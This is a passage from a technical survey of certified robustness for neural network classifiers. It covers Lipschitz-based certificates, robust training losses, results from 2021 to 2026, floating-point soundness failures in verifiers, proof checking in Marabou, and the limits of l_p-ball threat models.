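A network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 cannot do this, and its margins are so small that it appears undecided about almost every input. If one of ten classes scores 0.34 higher than each of the other nine, the softmax gives it a probability of only 0.14. The usual remedy is to divide the scores by a temperature t before the softmax. With t = 0.1, the same lead gives a probability of 0.77. Brau and colleagues report that higher temperatures improve certified accuracy at large radii but reduce ordinary accuracy.

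*LiST* (Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues, 2026) sets this trade-off automatically. Dividing the scores by t has the same effect as multiplying the permitted Lipschitz constant by 1/t, so the method adjusts the constant instead of t. After each epoch, it raises or lowers the constant to bring the network's confidence closer to its accuracy on held-out images. In one experiment, the best match came at a constant of about 32. This saves tuning, but a close match does not mean that the certified radii are large enough for a particular use.

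The losses below add the required radius ε to the training objective. They differ in how they treat inputs that are easy or hard to certify.

**Abstain class.** GloRo Nets include the score for the abstain class ⊥ in the softmax and never count ⊥ as correct, so the loss is high if the network misclassifies an input or cannot certify it. For the running classifier at x = 1 with ε = 0.4, the cross-entropy is 1.08 under the product bound and 0.92 under the true constant, so training can reduce the loss by lowering the bound as well as by raising the margin. Easy inputs soon have a low loss, while hard ones need both a correct label and a certificate. Leino and colleagues got better results from a variant with separate terms for correctness and robustness, which lets the user set the balance between them.

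A **margin offset** loss subtracts a fixed amount from the correct class's score before the softmax, typically √2·L·ε, the margin that a certificate of radius ε requires. The correct class therefore gets the highest probability only if its original score leads every other class's by that much. The offset is the same for every input, even one the network still misclassifies, and for every competing class, however far behind.

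The ⊥ score depends on only one competing class at a time. On Tiny-ImageNet, with its 200 classes, Hu, Zou and colleagues found that the strongest competitor changed between epochs for more than 30% of training images early in training. Progress against one class could then be lost while the network trained against another. Their loss, EMMA ("Efficient Margin Maximization"), raises the scores of all competing classes at once. The increase for each class is the radius that the network can currently certify against it, limited to between 0 and ε, times the pair constant.

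Suppose outer is the correct label in the running classifier, ε is 0.4 and we use the true constant of 1:

| Input | Current radius | Radius used | Inner score in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| x = 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| x = 0.3 | None (misclassified) | 0 | 0.5 |

The misclassified input gets ordinary cross-entropy, so training corrects its predicted class before increasing its radius. At x = 0.7, the adjusted inner score ties with the outer score, so training keeps widening the margin. At x = 1, the increase stops at the required radius. In LiResNet, switching from the GloRo variant to EMMA raised certified robust accuracy from 66.2% to 66.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 28.8% to 30.3% on Tiny-ImageNet. The larger gain on Tiny-ImageNet fits the explanation that EMMA helps most when there are many classes.

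Lai and colleagues argue that a network with a small Lipschitz constant cannot give every input a large margin, so training should not use its limited capacity on inputs that already have one. Their logit annealing loss multiplies cross-entropy, computed with an offset and a temperature, by (1 − p)^β, where p is the predicted probability of the correct class. With β = 2, an input with p = 0.9 keeps 1% of its loss, and one with p = 0.1 keeps 81%.

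On CIFAR-100, annealing raised the median certified radius from 0.258 to 0.284. A loss that rewarded ever larger margins reached 0.275, but its radii varied more between inputs. However, annealing can reduce the largest certificates. In the larger BRONet on CIFAR-10, it raised certified robust accuracy from 70.2% to 70.6% at radius 36/255 but lowered it from 43.0% to 42.5% at 108/255.

### Adding training data

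More data improves certified accuracy much more than any of these changes to the loss. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, found that doubling the training set adds about 5 percentage points of certified robust accuracy at radius 36/255. The gain per doubling is close to zero with very little data, then becomes steady, and shrinks again as accuracy approaches its limit.

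New labelled photographs are hard to collect, so researchers often generate images with a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into an image step by step. If the diffusion model is trained only on the original training set, the generated images contain no information from the test set. On CIFAR-10, four million generated images raised BRONet's certified robust accuracy at radius 36/255 from 70.6% to 78.3%, and its ordinary accuracy from 81.6% to 87.2%. On ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, two million generated images raised certified robust accuracy from 37.6% to 40.7%.

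These gains are smaller than the 5-point rule suggests. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so adding four million doubles the training set more than six times, which would add over 30 points under that rule. BRONet gained fewer than 8. Generated images may help less than real ones, or the network may have been too small to use them all. *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023) tested up to ten million generated images and found that larger models and longer training could raise certified accuracy further.

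Large networks also need the extra data to avoid overfitting. Without it, enlarging LipNeXt from 64 to 256 million parameters on CIFAR-10 raised accuracy from 81.5% to 85.0% but lowered certified robust accuracy at radius 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%. With generated images, a version with 512 million parameters reached 55.8% certified robust accuracy at that radius.

### Certified accuracy from 2021 to 2026

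All figures in the table are for the l_2 norm, and all the certificates are deterministic.

| Network | Dataset | Radius | Generated images | Accuracy | Certified robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloRo (2021) | MNIST | 1.58 | No | 97.0% | 62.8% |
| GloRo (2021) | CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | No | 77.0% | 58.4% |
| LiResNet (2023) | CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | Yes | 82.1% | 70.1% |
| BRONet (2025) | CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | Yes | 87.2% | 78.3% |
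| LipNeXt (2026) | CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | Yes | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| LiResNet (2023) | ImageNet | 36/255 | No | 45.6% | 35.0% |
| BRONet (2025) | ImageNet | 36/255 | Yes | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| LipNeXt (2026) | ImageNet | 36/255 | No | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| LipNeXt (2026) | ImageNet | 1 | No | 41.0% | 22.4% |

In 2021, the GloRo result on MNIST was about 15 points above the previous best for a deterministic method and slightly above randomized smoothing's 59.1%. On CIFAR-10, smoothing did better than GloRo, with 64.2%, but took more than ten hours to certify the test set, while GloRo took less than a second.

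Part of GloRo's remaining gap on CIFAR-10 came from its loose Lipschitz bound. The network classified 69.2% of the test images correctly under an attack, and 58.4% were certified, so its true robust accuracy lies between those two figures. Leino and colleagues estimated that an exact Lipschitz constant could raise the certified figure to at most about 64%.

LiResNet was the first network with deterministic certificates on ImageNet, according to Hu, Zou and colleagues, and it certified all 50,000 validation images in less than a minute. LipNeXt then showed that much larger networks could do better, using one or two billion parameters on ImageNet compared with BRONet's 86 million. In tests on 400 of the ImageNet classes at radius 1, making the network four times wider raised certified robust accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%. Adding layers helped only up to 64.

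### The price in ordinary accuracy

Certified training usually lowers ordinary accuracy. With the same architecture, standard training reached 85.7% on CIFAR-10, while GloRo reached 77.0%. On MNIST, accuracy fell only from 99.0% to 97.0%. Extra data and larger networks have since narrowed the gap on CIFAR-10, but LipNeXt reaches just 57.0% on ImageNet, where ordinary networks have exceeded 80% for years.

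How much accuracy a network loses also depends on the radius it is trained for. The two ImageNet results for LipNeXt come from separately trained networks of the same size, and training for radius 1 instead of 36/255 lowered accuracy from 57.0% to 41.0%.

The ranking of networks by certified robust accuracy can change with the radius, so a user should choose the radius before comparing them. On CIFAR-10 without generated images, an older network called AOL has a certified robust accuracy of 49.0% at radius 108/255, compared with 43.3% for the 256-million-parameter LipNeXt. But at 36/255, AOL has 64.0% and LipNeXt has 73.2%. AOL's ordinary accuracy is also 13 points lower than LipNeXt's.

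### Comparing certified figures

Certified robust accuracy at one radius is a poor guide to its value at another, even for an ideal classifier. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) calculates the highest certified accuracy possible when examples of different classes lie close together or overlap. This upper limit falls as the radius grows. It falls faster on CIFAR-10 than on FashionMNIST, a dataset of clothing images, so the same radius can be a harder requirement on one dataset than on another.

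The meaning of a radius also depends on the number of pixels. An l_2 change of 36/255 can shift a single colour value by 36 of the 255 steps in an 8-bit image. Spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, it shifts each by 0.65 of a step. On a standard ImageNet input, with 150,528 values, the same even spread shifts each by less than a tenth of a step.

The two results also use different norms, so their certified accuracies don't show which network is more robust. The better of Kaulen's two CIFAR-10 networks has a certified robust accuracy of 66.04% at l_inf radius 2/255, while LipNeXt has 81.7% at l_2 radius 36/255. LipNeXt's certificates guarantee an l_inf radius of only 0.65/255, about a third of the radius used for Kaulen's network. A proof at l_inf radius 2/255 guarantees an l_2 radius of only 2/255, one eighteenth of LipNeXt's.

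## Checking that the proof holds for the program that runs

Almost all the guarantees so far are theorems about real numbers, but a deployed network runs on floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits. The common 32-bit format, float32, keeps 24 binary digits, so each operation can introduce a relative error of up to about 6 × 10^−8. This rounding means that the order of operations can change the result. In float32, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, because the first sum rounds back to 100,000,000, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. Two programs that add the same weighted inputs in different orders can therefore produce different scores.

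Rounding in either the network's computation or the verifier's own can invalidate a proof. Most verifiers ignore both. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) lists α,β-CROWN, Marabou, NeuralSAT and nnenum among the tools that assume real arithmetic throughout. PyRAT protects its own computation by using intervals that allow for rounding. Verifiers can also contain ordinary bugs, which can have much larger effects than rounding.

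### Reluplex's safeguards

Reluplex uses floating-point numbers because exact fractions would usually make it at least ten times slower. A large query can take millions of pivots, and each one rounds the tableau's coefficients again. The program tries to avoid pivots that divide by very small numbers. After every 5,000 pivots, it also recomputes the basic variables from the original equations, using the current values of the non-basic variables, and adds up the differences from the stored values. If the total exceeds 10^−6, it rebuilds the tableau from the original equations with a short series of pivots. Most of the aircraft experiments needed no more than two rebuilds.

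Reluplex's developers say that these measures increase confidence in the results but do not guarantee soundness. An UNSAT answer may depend on a bound that the solver derived from an inaccurate row, and rebuilding the tableau later does not correct that bound.

### False proofs from a complete verifier

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) showed how to find false proofs systematically. They tested MIPVerify, a complete verifier that encodes the network as a mixed-integer program and solves it with Gurobi. They darkened a test image until MIPVerify could only just prove the network robust around it, so that the margin was almost zero somewhere in the l_inf ball. Then they made tiny random changes near that point, staying inside the ball, until floating-point rounding in the running network changed the label.

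They tried this with 32 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and with five PyTorch implementations of convolution. Of the 320 combinations of image and implementation, 82 produced an adversarial example that MIPVerify had ruled out. One implementation, which is faster but less precise than the others, accounted for 32 of these.

This does not mean that a quarter of ordinary proofs are false, because the method looks for borderline images. But an attacker who controls the input can look for them too.

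Loose bounds offer some protection. CROWN, an incomplete verifier that uses linear bound propagation, proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but for none of the darkened ones. This protection isn't reliable, because Jia and Rinard also constructed a network for which CROWN produced a false proof.

Jia and Rinard warn that proving a slightly larger radius than necessary, such as 0.1 for a claim about 0.09999, does not guarantee that the claim holds when the network runs, because the effect of rounding depends on the network's weights. An exact solver would remove the verifier's own errors, but its results would apply only to a network that also runs in exact arithmetic. A solver that rounds every bound in the safe direction would have to model the particular program that runs the network.

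Another option is to restrict the weights and node values to multiples of fixed step sizes. If the steps are large enough, rounding each result to the nearest permitted value removes the numerical error, so the network computes exactly what the verifier assumes. However, researchers had done much less work on training such networks to be robust.

### A formally verified Lipschitz certifier

A Lipschitz certifier is a much smaller program than a complete verifier, so its code is easier to prove correct. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) proved one correct in Dafny, a programming language whose built-in verifier checks code against conditions the programmer has stated.

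Their certifier has two stages. The first runs once per network and computes an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of each score difference, using Gram iteration for the layer norms. The second takes a prediction's scores and a radius ε, and accepts only if these bounds rule out a change of label.

The proof shows that whenever the second stage accepts, any input that produces those scores is locally robust at radius ε. It covers the code itself, including the step that shortens the numbers in each Gram iteration to 16 decimal places and adds the resulting error to the bound. The certifier calculates with exact fractions, so it has no uncontrolled rounding. The proof takes a few standard facts as axioms, including the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and the two facts behind Gram iteration. It applies only to fully connected ReLU networks without biases, and it treats the network's arithmetic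 as exact.

Tobler and colleagues also found three flaws in the original program by Leino and colleagues, each of which could produce false certificates.

The first was in power iteration, which divides a vector by its length in every round. To avoid dividing by zero, the program added 10^−9 to the length. In a layer with very small weights, this number can be larger than the length, so the vector shrinks and the estimated norm is too low. To demonstrate the problem, Tobler and colleagues repeatedly halved the weights of one layer of an ordinary MNIST network while doubling those of the next, which does not change what the network computes. The program then reported a certified robust accuracy of 98.42% at an l_2 radius of 1.58. Attacks found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the certified test images.

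The second flaw was in how the program handled ties. When it calculated the score of the abstain class ⊥, it left out every class that shared the highest score instead of only the predicted class. In the running example, both classes score 0.5 at x = 0.5, so the correct ⊥ score is 0.5 + ε and the classifier should abstain. The faulty program would leave out both classes, set the ⊥ score to minus infinity, and certify the input at every radius, even though it lies on the decision boundary.

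The third was a rounding error. For extremely small weights, the program computed a Lipschitz constant of 0 and certified every input at every radius.

None of these flaws contradicts the theorems of Leino and colleagues, because the program did not compute what the theorems describe. On three networks trained as usual for this kind of certificate, the verified certifier's certified robust accuracy was only 0.01 to 0.22 percentage points lower than the original program's. Its drawback was the time needed to compute the Lipschitz bounds, which was 17 minutes for the MNIST network and 19 hours for the CIFAR-10 network. After that, certifying a prediction took about 8 milliseconds.

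### Rounding in the network itself

A global Lipschitz bound is usually larger than necessary, and the excess might be enough to cover the network's rounding errors. Murray tested this on the three networks from the Dafny study. A search found false certificates for all three, but only at radii between about 4 × 10^−8 and 2 × 10^−6, far too small to matter in practice. At the Dafny study's radii, between 0.141 and 0.3, another search found no false certificates for ordinary test images.

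The outcome was different when an attacker could choose the weights. Murray altered the networks to make their rounding errors much larger without changing their Lipschitz bounds. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, so an ordinary test would not raise much suspicion. At the same radii, the search now found counterexamples to the certificates of 24 test images for MNIST, 204 for Fashion MNIST and 370 for CIFAR-10. That was between 0.25% and 7.9% of the certified images, depending on the dataset, and the search may have missed others.

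Using a larger Lipschitz constant would not solve the problem, because rounding can shift a score by a fixed amount even if two inputs are almost identical. Murray therefore keeps the Lipschitz constant K of the exact network and subtracts a separate allowance for rounding. The new condition for each competing class is

computed margin − K·ε − (E_x + E_ball) > 0

Here the margin is measured against that class, E_x bounds the margin's rounding error at the input x, and E_ball bounds that error at every input within distance ε of x.

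The exact margin at x is at most E_x below the computed margin at x. For any x' in the ball, the exact margin at x' is at most K·ε below the exact margin at x, and the computed margin at x' is at most E_ball below the exact margin at x'. So if the condition holds, the computed margin at x' is positive. For the running classifier at x = 1 with ε = 0.4 and K = 1, the first two terms of the condition leave 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1, so the certificate still holds if E_x + E_ball < 0.1.

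The method derives these bounds layer by layer. If D is a bound on the error entering a layer, the error leaving it is at most α·D + β. Here α, which is slightly larger than the layer's spectral norm, accounts for the growth of existing errors, and β for new rounding errors, which grow with the number of inputs to each node and the size of the values. The method also checks that no input in the ball can produce a number too large for the format.

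Before deployment, a user can tighten the bounds by also running the network in float64, whose relative rounding error is about 500 million times smaller than float32's. The measured difference between the two runs replaces some of the worst-case assumptions. The table shows the percentage of test inputs certified for networks that run in float32. HIGGS is a particle physics dataset, and the two EMNIST datasets contain handwritten characters.

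| Dataset | Radius | Ignoring the network's rounding | With rounding bounds | With measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |
| HIGGS | 0.1 | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 0.3 | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 0.3 | 77.75% | 74.06% | 76.24% |

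The large loss on CIFAR-10 comes from the length of its input vectors relative to the radius. The rounding allowance grows with the length of the input vector, while K·ε grows with the radius. The input vectors are about 207 times as long as the radius on CIFAR-10, compared with 35 times for the 62-class EMNIST network. The EMNIST network has the same architecture but loses only about one percentage point, so network size doesn't explain the loss on CIFAR-10.

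The new method rejected every false certificate the searches had found, and it certified nothing on the altered networks at the radii in question. Because it runs most of Gram iteration in float64 and adds a bound on the rounding error, it computes the CIFAR-10 norms in about 20 seconds, compared with 19 hours for the Dafny program.

Murray compared the method with ERAN, the only other public verifier known to the author that accounts for rounding in networks of this size. ERAN's GPUPoly component bounds each node with linear functions and, for each product in its analysis, adds an allowance for rounding. The table gives certified robust accuracy for float32 networks. The last column shows results from a version of GPUPoly modified to underestimate rounding, so those results are not sound.

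| Dataset | Lipschitz method, with measurements | GPUPoly as released | GPUPoly with reduced allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.31% | 90.46% | 96.73% |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.08% | 0.02% | 17.49% |
| CIFAR-10 | 27.52% | 0.02% | 3.00% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 75.01% | 0.00% | 52.13% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 70.06% | 0.00% | 0.69% |

GPUPoly had the easier task, because it had to prove robustness only within an l_inf ball that fits inside the l_2 ball, but all five networks had been trained for Lipschitz certification. On CIFAR-10, GPUPoly does better if rounding is ignored, with 41.26% against 35.95%, but does worse once its rounding allowances are included.

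Murray checked the method's theory with the proof assistant Rocq, but the Python program that implements it has not been proved correct. The theory assumes standard rounding and does not cover every specialised operation on modern accelerators. In the 16-bit format float16, the rounding bounds are so large that the program certifies nothing.

### Proofs that a small program can check

A complete verifier can record a proof of each UNSAT answer for a small, separate program to check. Proving the verifier's own code correct would be a much larger task.

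*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* describes how Marabou does this. The method relies on a version of Farkas' lemma, which says that if a set of linear equations has no solution within given bounds, we can multiply the equations by suitable numbers and add them up to get a single equation that is visibly impossible within those bounds. The list of multipliers is the proof. Simplex already combines equations in this way, so the solver only has to keep track of the multipliers.

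For a network with ReLUs, the proof is a tree that follows the solver's case splits. Take the unsatisfiable query that asks whether the running network can output at least 1.5 for an input between −1 and 1. We can write its equations as

- E1: x − b1 = 0
- E2: −x − b2 = 0
- E3: f1 + f2 − y = 0

with −1 ≤ x ≤ 1, y ≥ 1.5, and f1 and f2 at least 0. The tree has a root and two leaves, one for each state of the first ReLU:

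| Node | Added constraints | Lemma | Combined equation | Largest possible left side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root | None | f2 ≤ 1, because E2 gives b2 = −x ≤ 1 | – | – |
| First ReLU active | b1 ≥ 0 and E4: b1 − f1 = 0 | f2 ≤ 0, because E1 + E2 gives b2 = −b1 ≤ 0 | E1 + E3 + E4: x + f2 − y = 0 | 1 + 0 − 1.5 = −0.5 |
| First ReLU inactive | b1 ≤ 0 and f1 = 0 | None | E3: f1 + f2 − y = 0 | 0 + 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 |

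In both leaves, the left side would have to be 0 but cannot exceed −0.5, so neither has a solution. The multipliers for E1 to E4 are 1, 0, 1 and 1 in the active case. In the inactive case, which has no E4, they are 0, 0 and 1.

The lemmas are necessary because the upper bounds on f2 come from the second ReLU, and no combination of the linear equations would produce them. Each lemma must follow from a rule built into the checker, such as "if b ≤ u, then f ≤ max(0, u)". A lemma holds in every node below the one where it appears.

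The checker first confirms that the root contains the original query. It then checks that every split in the tree covers both states of a ReLU, that every lemma follows from a permitted rule, and that the combined equation in every leaf cannot be satisfied. These checks use only simple arithmetic, without any division.

A query can have more than one proof. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) gives an example that needs two lemmas and no splits. The running query also has a proof without splits, because propagating bounds backwards from the output shows that b1 and b2 are at least 0.5. Adding E1 and E2 then gives −b1 − b2 = 0, which is impossible because the left side is at most −1.

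In tests on the aircraft networks, Marabou returned UNSAT for 113 queries, and the proofs had more than 1.46 million leaves in total. The checker rejected 77 leaves, which affected 16 queries. The SMT solver cvc5 then proved each of the 77 cases unsatisfiable in less than 20 seconds, so Marabou's answers were right despite the faulty proofs. Recording the proofs added 5.7% to the running time on average.

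Proofs can become very large. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that their size depends heavily on the number of splits. Wu and colleagues write that Marabou can record proofs only with some of its features, which in 2024 did not include parallel solving. In the original experiments, Marabou simplified each query before it started recording, so the proofs did not cover the simplification.

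The checker can contain errors too. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) describes a new version of Marabou's checker written in Imandra, a programming language and theorem prover. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) describes that version's successor, Imarabou, which uses exact arithmetic and has a formally verified core.

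Even with a perfect checker, rounding in the deployed network could produce a counterexample like those of Jia and Rinard, because the proof assumes exact arithmetic.

### Errors in the 2026 competition

Organisers of the annual competition do not yet require tools to prove UNSAT answers. If two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must supply a valid counterexample.

Ladner and colleagues count wrong answers and missing counterexamples together for each tool in the main track. Agate, an early prototype, had 955, NeuralSAT had 94, nnenum 58, SuperSimple 14, ACT 10 and SobolBox 2. CORA and α,β-CROWN had 1 each, and the other five tools, including Vibecheck and PyRAT, had none. A count of zero does not prove that a tool is sound, because a false UNSAT answer can go unnoticed if no other tool finds a counterexample.

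The organisers also changed how they check counterexamples. Earlier competitions allowed small constraint violations to make up for rounding, so two contradictory answers could both count as correct. For example, suppose a query asks whether the running network can output at least 1.00005 for an input between −1 and 1. The correct answer is UNSAT, but with an input tolerance of 0.0001, x = 1.00005 would count as a counterexample.

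Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample's input must satisfy its constraints exactly. The organisers run the network on that input with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime and check the output. If the output also satisfies its constraints exactly, the counterexample is valid and disproves any UNSAT answers from other tools. If the output misses by at most 0.0001, the tool that found the counterexample still gets full points, but the organisers do not penalise tools that answered UNSAT. They acknowledge that the result of a very close case can still depend on how ONNX Runtime rounds.

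In future, the organisers want to use known correct answers where a benchmark has them. In the longer term, they want to require proofs of UNSAT answers.

### What to check in a claimed proof

Anyone who has to rely on a proof should check the following:

- **The query and the network.** The proof should refer to the same weights and input scaling as the deployed program. The norm, radius and output condition should match the claim.
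- **Counterexamples.** Run the input through the deployed program, and check the input constraints without any tolerance.
- **UNSAT answers.** Ask for a recorded proof and check it with a separate program, preferably one that uses exact arithmetic. The proof should start from the original query, not a simplified version. If the verifier cannot record proofs, run a second, independently written verifier and attack the deployed network.
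- **Lipschitz certificates.** Find out how the program computed the layer norms, because power iteration approaches them from below. Two simple tests would have exposed the flaws in the original program: an input with tied scores should never receive a certificate, and halving one ReLU layer's weights and biases while doubling the next layer's weights should not enlarge any radius.
- **Rounding.** The guarantee should specify the number format and the software and hardware it covers. Moving a network from float32 to float16, or from a CPU to a GPU, may invalidate it.
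- **The source of the weights.** If the network comes from someone you do not trust, a proof that ignores rounding is not enough, even if the network performs normally in tests.
- **The verifier's record.** Run it on problems with known answers, such as the sat_relu formulas and the planted counterexamples in SoundnessBench.

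## Perturbations that are not l_p balls

Reluplex requires only an input region described by linear constraints, so it does not need a norm. The aircraft properties give each input its own range in its own unit, so the user does not have to decide how many feet are equivalent to one radian.

A Lipschitz certificate needs a distance, but not necessarily an l_p norm. Brau and colleagues define robustness for any distance and note that their derivation of the certificate does not depend on which one is used. But most constructions limit each layer's spectral norm, which fixes the distance as l_2. Rescaling the inputs before the first layer can let some change more than others, but this only turns the l_2 ball into an ellipsoid.

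### Converting between norms

A certificate in one norm always guarantees some radius in the others. For an input with n values, a certificate of radius r gives:

| Norm of the certificate | Guaranteed l_1 radius | Guaranteed l_2 radius | Guaranteed l_inf radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| l_1 | r | r/√n | r/n |
| l_2 | r | r | r/√n |
| l_inf | r | r | r |

Because a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, an l_2 certificate of 36/255 guarantees an l_inf radius of only 0.65/255. Guaranteeing an l_inf radius of 2/255 requires an l_2 certificate of 111/255.

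The true l_inf radius may be much larger than the one converted from an l_2 certificate. Lai and colleagues attacked their l_2-certified network, BRONet, with l_inf perturbations of 2/255, and it classified 68.8% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly. Its certificates cover only 42.5% of the images at l_2 radius 108/255, which converts to just under 2/255 in l_inf. The best network in the comparison built for l_inf certificates had a certified robust accuracy of 62.7% at 2/255, although its accuracy under attack was slightly lower than BRONet's, at 65.9%. At 8/255 the l_inf methods were clearly ahead. BRONet's accuracy under attack was 21.0%, while the best l_inf method had a certified accuracy of 35.3%, though its ordinary accuracy was about 50%, compared with 81.6% for BRONet.

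For some classifiers we can avoid the conversion by computing each radius directly. A nearest prototype classifier stores a few labelled examples, or prototypes, and gives each input the label of the closest one. If it measures closeness in l_2, the boundary between two prototypes is a plane, and a simple formula gives the distance to that plane in any l_p norm. *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) used this to certify 85.8% of MNIST test images against changes of up to 1 in l_1, 0.3 in l_2 and 0.1 in l_inf. Conversion would have needed an l_2 radius of 2.8 to cover that l_inf radius, and the classifier is robust on only 56.1% of the images even at an l_2 radius of 2.

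### Certificates built for l_inf

An l_inf ball is a box, so it suits methods that compute a range for each node. Interval bound propagation (IBP) trains a network on those ranges, which makes them narrow enough to prove robustness. Several of the l_inf methods in the BRONet comparison build on IBP.

A Lipschitz certificate can also use l_inf directly if the layers are designed for it. *Towards Certifying L-infinity Robustness using Neural Networks with L-inf-dist Neurons* (2021) replaces the weighted sum and activation in each node with

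‖x − w‖_inf + b

which is the l_inf distance from the node's input x to a learned vector w, plus a bias. By the triangle inequality, moving x by a distance r changes this value by at most r. The l_inf norm of the whole layer's change is the largest change in any node, so it is also at most r. A network of such layers therefore has an l_inf Lipschitz constant of at most 1, however deep it is. The certified radius is half the margin.

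The same construction fails for l_2. Each node that computes an l_2 distance still changes by at most r, but if all d nodes in a layer change by r, the layer's output moves by √d·r.

A single l_inf-distance node with w = 0 and b = 0 computes |x|, the same function as the running network, with a Lipschitz bound of exactly 1. No ReLU network that computes |x| has an l_inf product bound below 2. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) describes a more general design, SortNet, whose nodes can sort the values |x_i − w_i| and take a weighted sum of them. Putting all the weight on the largest value gives the l_inf-distance node.

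In Voráček and Hein's comparison, an l_inf-distance network had a certified robust accuracy of 93.1% on MNIST at radius 0.3, and a network trained with a variant of IBP had 93.0%.

### What an l_p ball leaves out and what it lets in

Many harmless changes lie far outside any ball that current methods can certify. Adding 0.1 to every value of a CIFAR-10 image makes it slightly brighter but moves it by 5.5 in l_2, about 39 times the usual radius of 36/255. Shifting a thin white line on a black background by one pixel turns some pixels from 0 to 1, the largest possible l_inf change. Small rotations and camera movements cause similar jumps wherever an image has sharp edges.

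An l_p ball can also contain changes that alter the right answer. Tramèr and colleagues replace the bird in a photograph of a goldfinch with a pineapple, an l_2 change of 19. Random noise of the same l_2 size is barely visible. A certificate around the original with a radius large enough to cover that noise also covers the pineapple image, so the certified network must classify the pineapple as a goldfinch.

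They measured the second problem on MNIST. They used a program to alter 100 test images by up to 0.4 in l_inf, trying to turn each digit into another, and one of the researchers altered 50 more by hand. At least 70% of the human evaluators agreed on a new label for 37% of the automated images and 88% of the handmade ones. They then tested a network with a certified robust accuracy of 87% at that radius. Its predictions matched the human labels on 63% of the automated images and 12% of the handmade ones.

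Robust training seems to make networks less likely to agree with people about images whose label has changed. On the automatically generated images of this kind, an ordinary network agreed with people 51% of the time, while five networks designed to be robust agreed 8% to 27% of the time.

A better distance would help, but a perfect one is unachievable because building it would be at least as hard as building a perfect classifier. A perfect distance would place every image closer to all images of the same class than to any image of another class. Given one labelled example per class, we could then classify any image correctly by finding the closest example.

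### The case for l_p balls as a minimum requirement

Voráček and Hein describe the l_p ball as a substitute for human judgment. If the radius is small enough, people cannot tell the images in the ball apart, so a classifier should give them all the same label. Tramèr and colleagues agree that classifiers should resist imperceptible changes. On this view, an l_p proof shows that a network meets a minimum requirement, though the network may still fail on a rotated image. Failing to meet the requirement is a clear defect. The requirement is precise and can be checked without trusting another model or a panel of people.

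This defence works only for small radii. The MNIST radius of 0.4 is 102/255, far more than the 2/255 or 8/255 common on CIFAR-10. Tramèr and colleagues cite a study in which l_inf changes of 25/255 reliably fooled human labellers on CIFAR-10, so a radius of 8/255 leaves some margin. But they found that training MNIST networks for radii even below 0.1 made them worse at detecting real changes of digit.

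### Physical parameters as inputs

If a harmless change depends on only a few numbers, we can make those numbers the network's inputs. To verify the network on an image x0 under a brightness change e, we add a first layer that computes x0 + e for every pixel and let e range from, say, −0.1 to 0.1. The layer is linear, so Reluplex can handle it, and the query has one unknown input instead of thousands. Pixel values must also stay between 0 and 1, so we clip each value v with two ReLUs, as ReLU(v) − ReLU(v − 1).

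Suppose an image has two pixels, p = 0.8 and q = 0.2, and a first layer passes p − q to the classifier from the running example. The difference is 0.6, so the label is outer, with a margin of 0.1. Adding the same amount e to both pixels leaves the difference unchanged, and the solver proves that the label is stable for every e between −0.1 and 0.1. The l_inf ball of radius 0.1 contains all of these brightness changes, but it also contains p = 0.7 and q = 0.3, where the difference is 0.4 and the label is inner. The classifier is therefore robust to the brightness changes even though it is not robust over the whole ball.

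The added layer helps a Lipschitz certificate too. In l_2, the score |p − q| has Lipschitz constant √2, so the margin of 0.1 certifies a radius of 0.07, which covers brightness changes of less than 0.05. If e is the input instead, its effects on p and q cancel and the Lipschitz constant is 0. The certificate then covers every brightness change that keeps both pixels between 0 and 1.

We can verify robustness to some perturbations without a solver. For example, shifting an image by up to three whole pixels horizontally and vertically gives only 49 versions, including the original, so we can run the network on all of them.

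Rotation by an arbitrary angle is harder, because the pixel values are not a linear function of the angle. One solution is to train a generator network that produces the changed images and verify it together with the classifier. Ladner and colleagues describe several benchmarks of this kind. In one, the generator applies a learned version of shearing (slanting) to handwritten digits. In another, it produces the view from a taxiing aircraft's camera, given the aircraft's position and heading and two variables for the surroundings. A proof covers every image the generator can produce within the stated ranges, but the solver does not check whether those images match real slanted digits or taxiways.

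### Ranges that stand in for the real change

The MetaRoom benchmark in the same competition concerns small camera movements indoors. It uses a detailed 3D scan of each scene to compute the images the camera would capture as it moved. The query lets each pixel vary freely between its lowest and highest values over the whole movement. The task is to prove that the network still gives the object the correct label out of 20.

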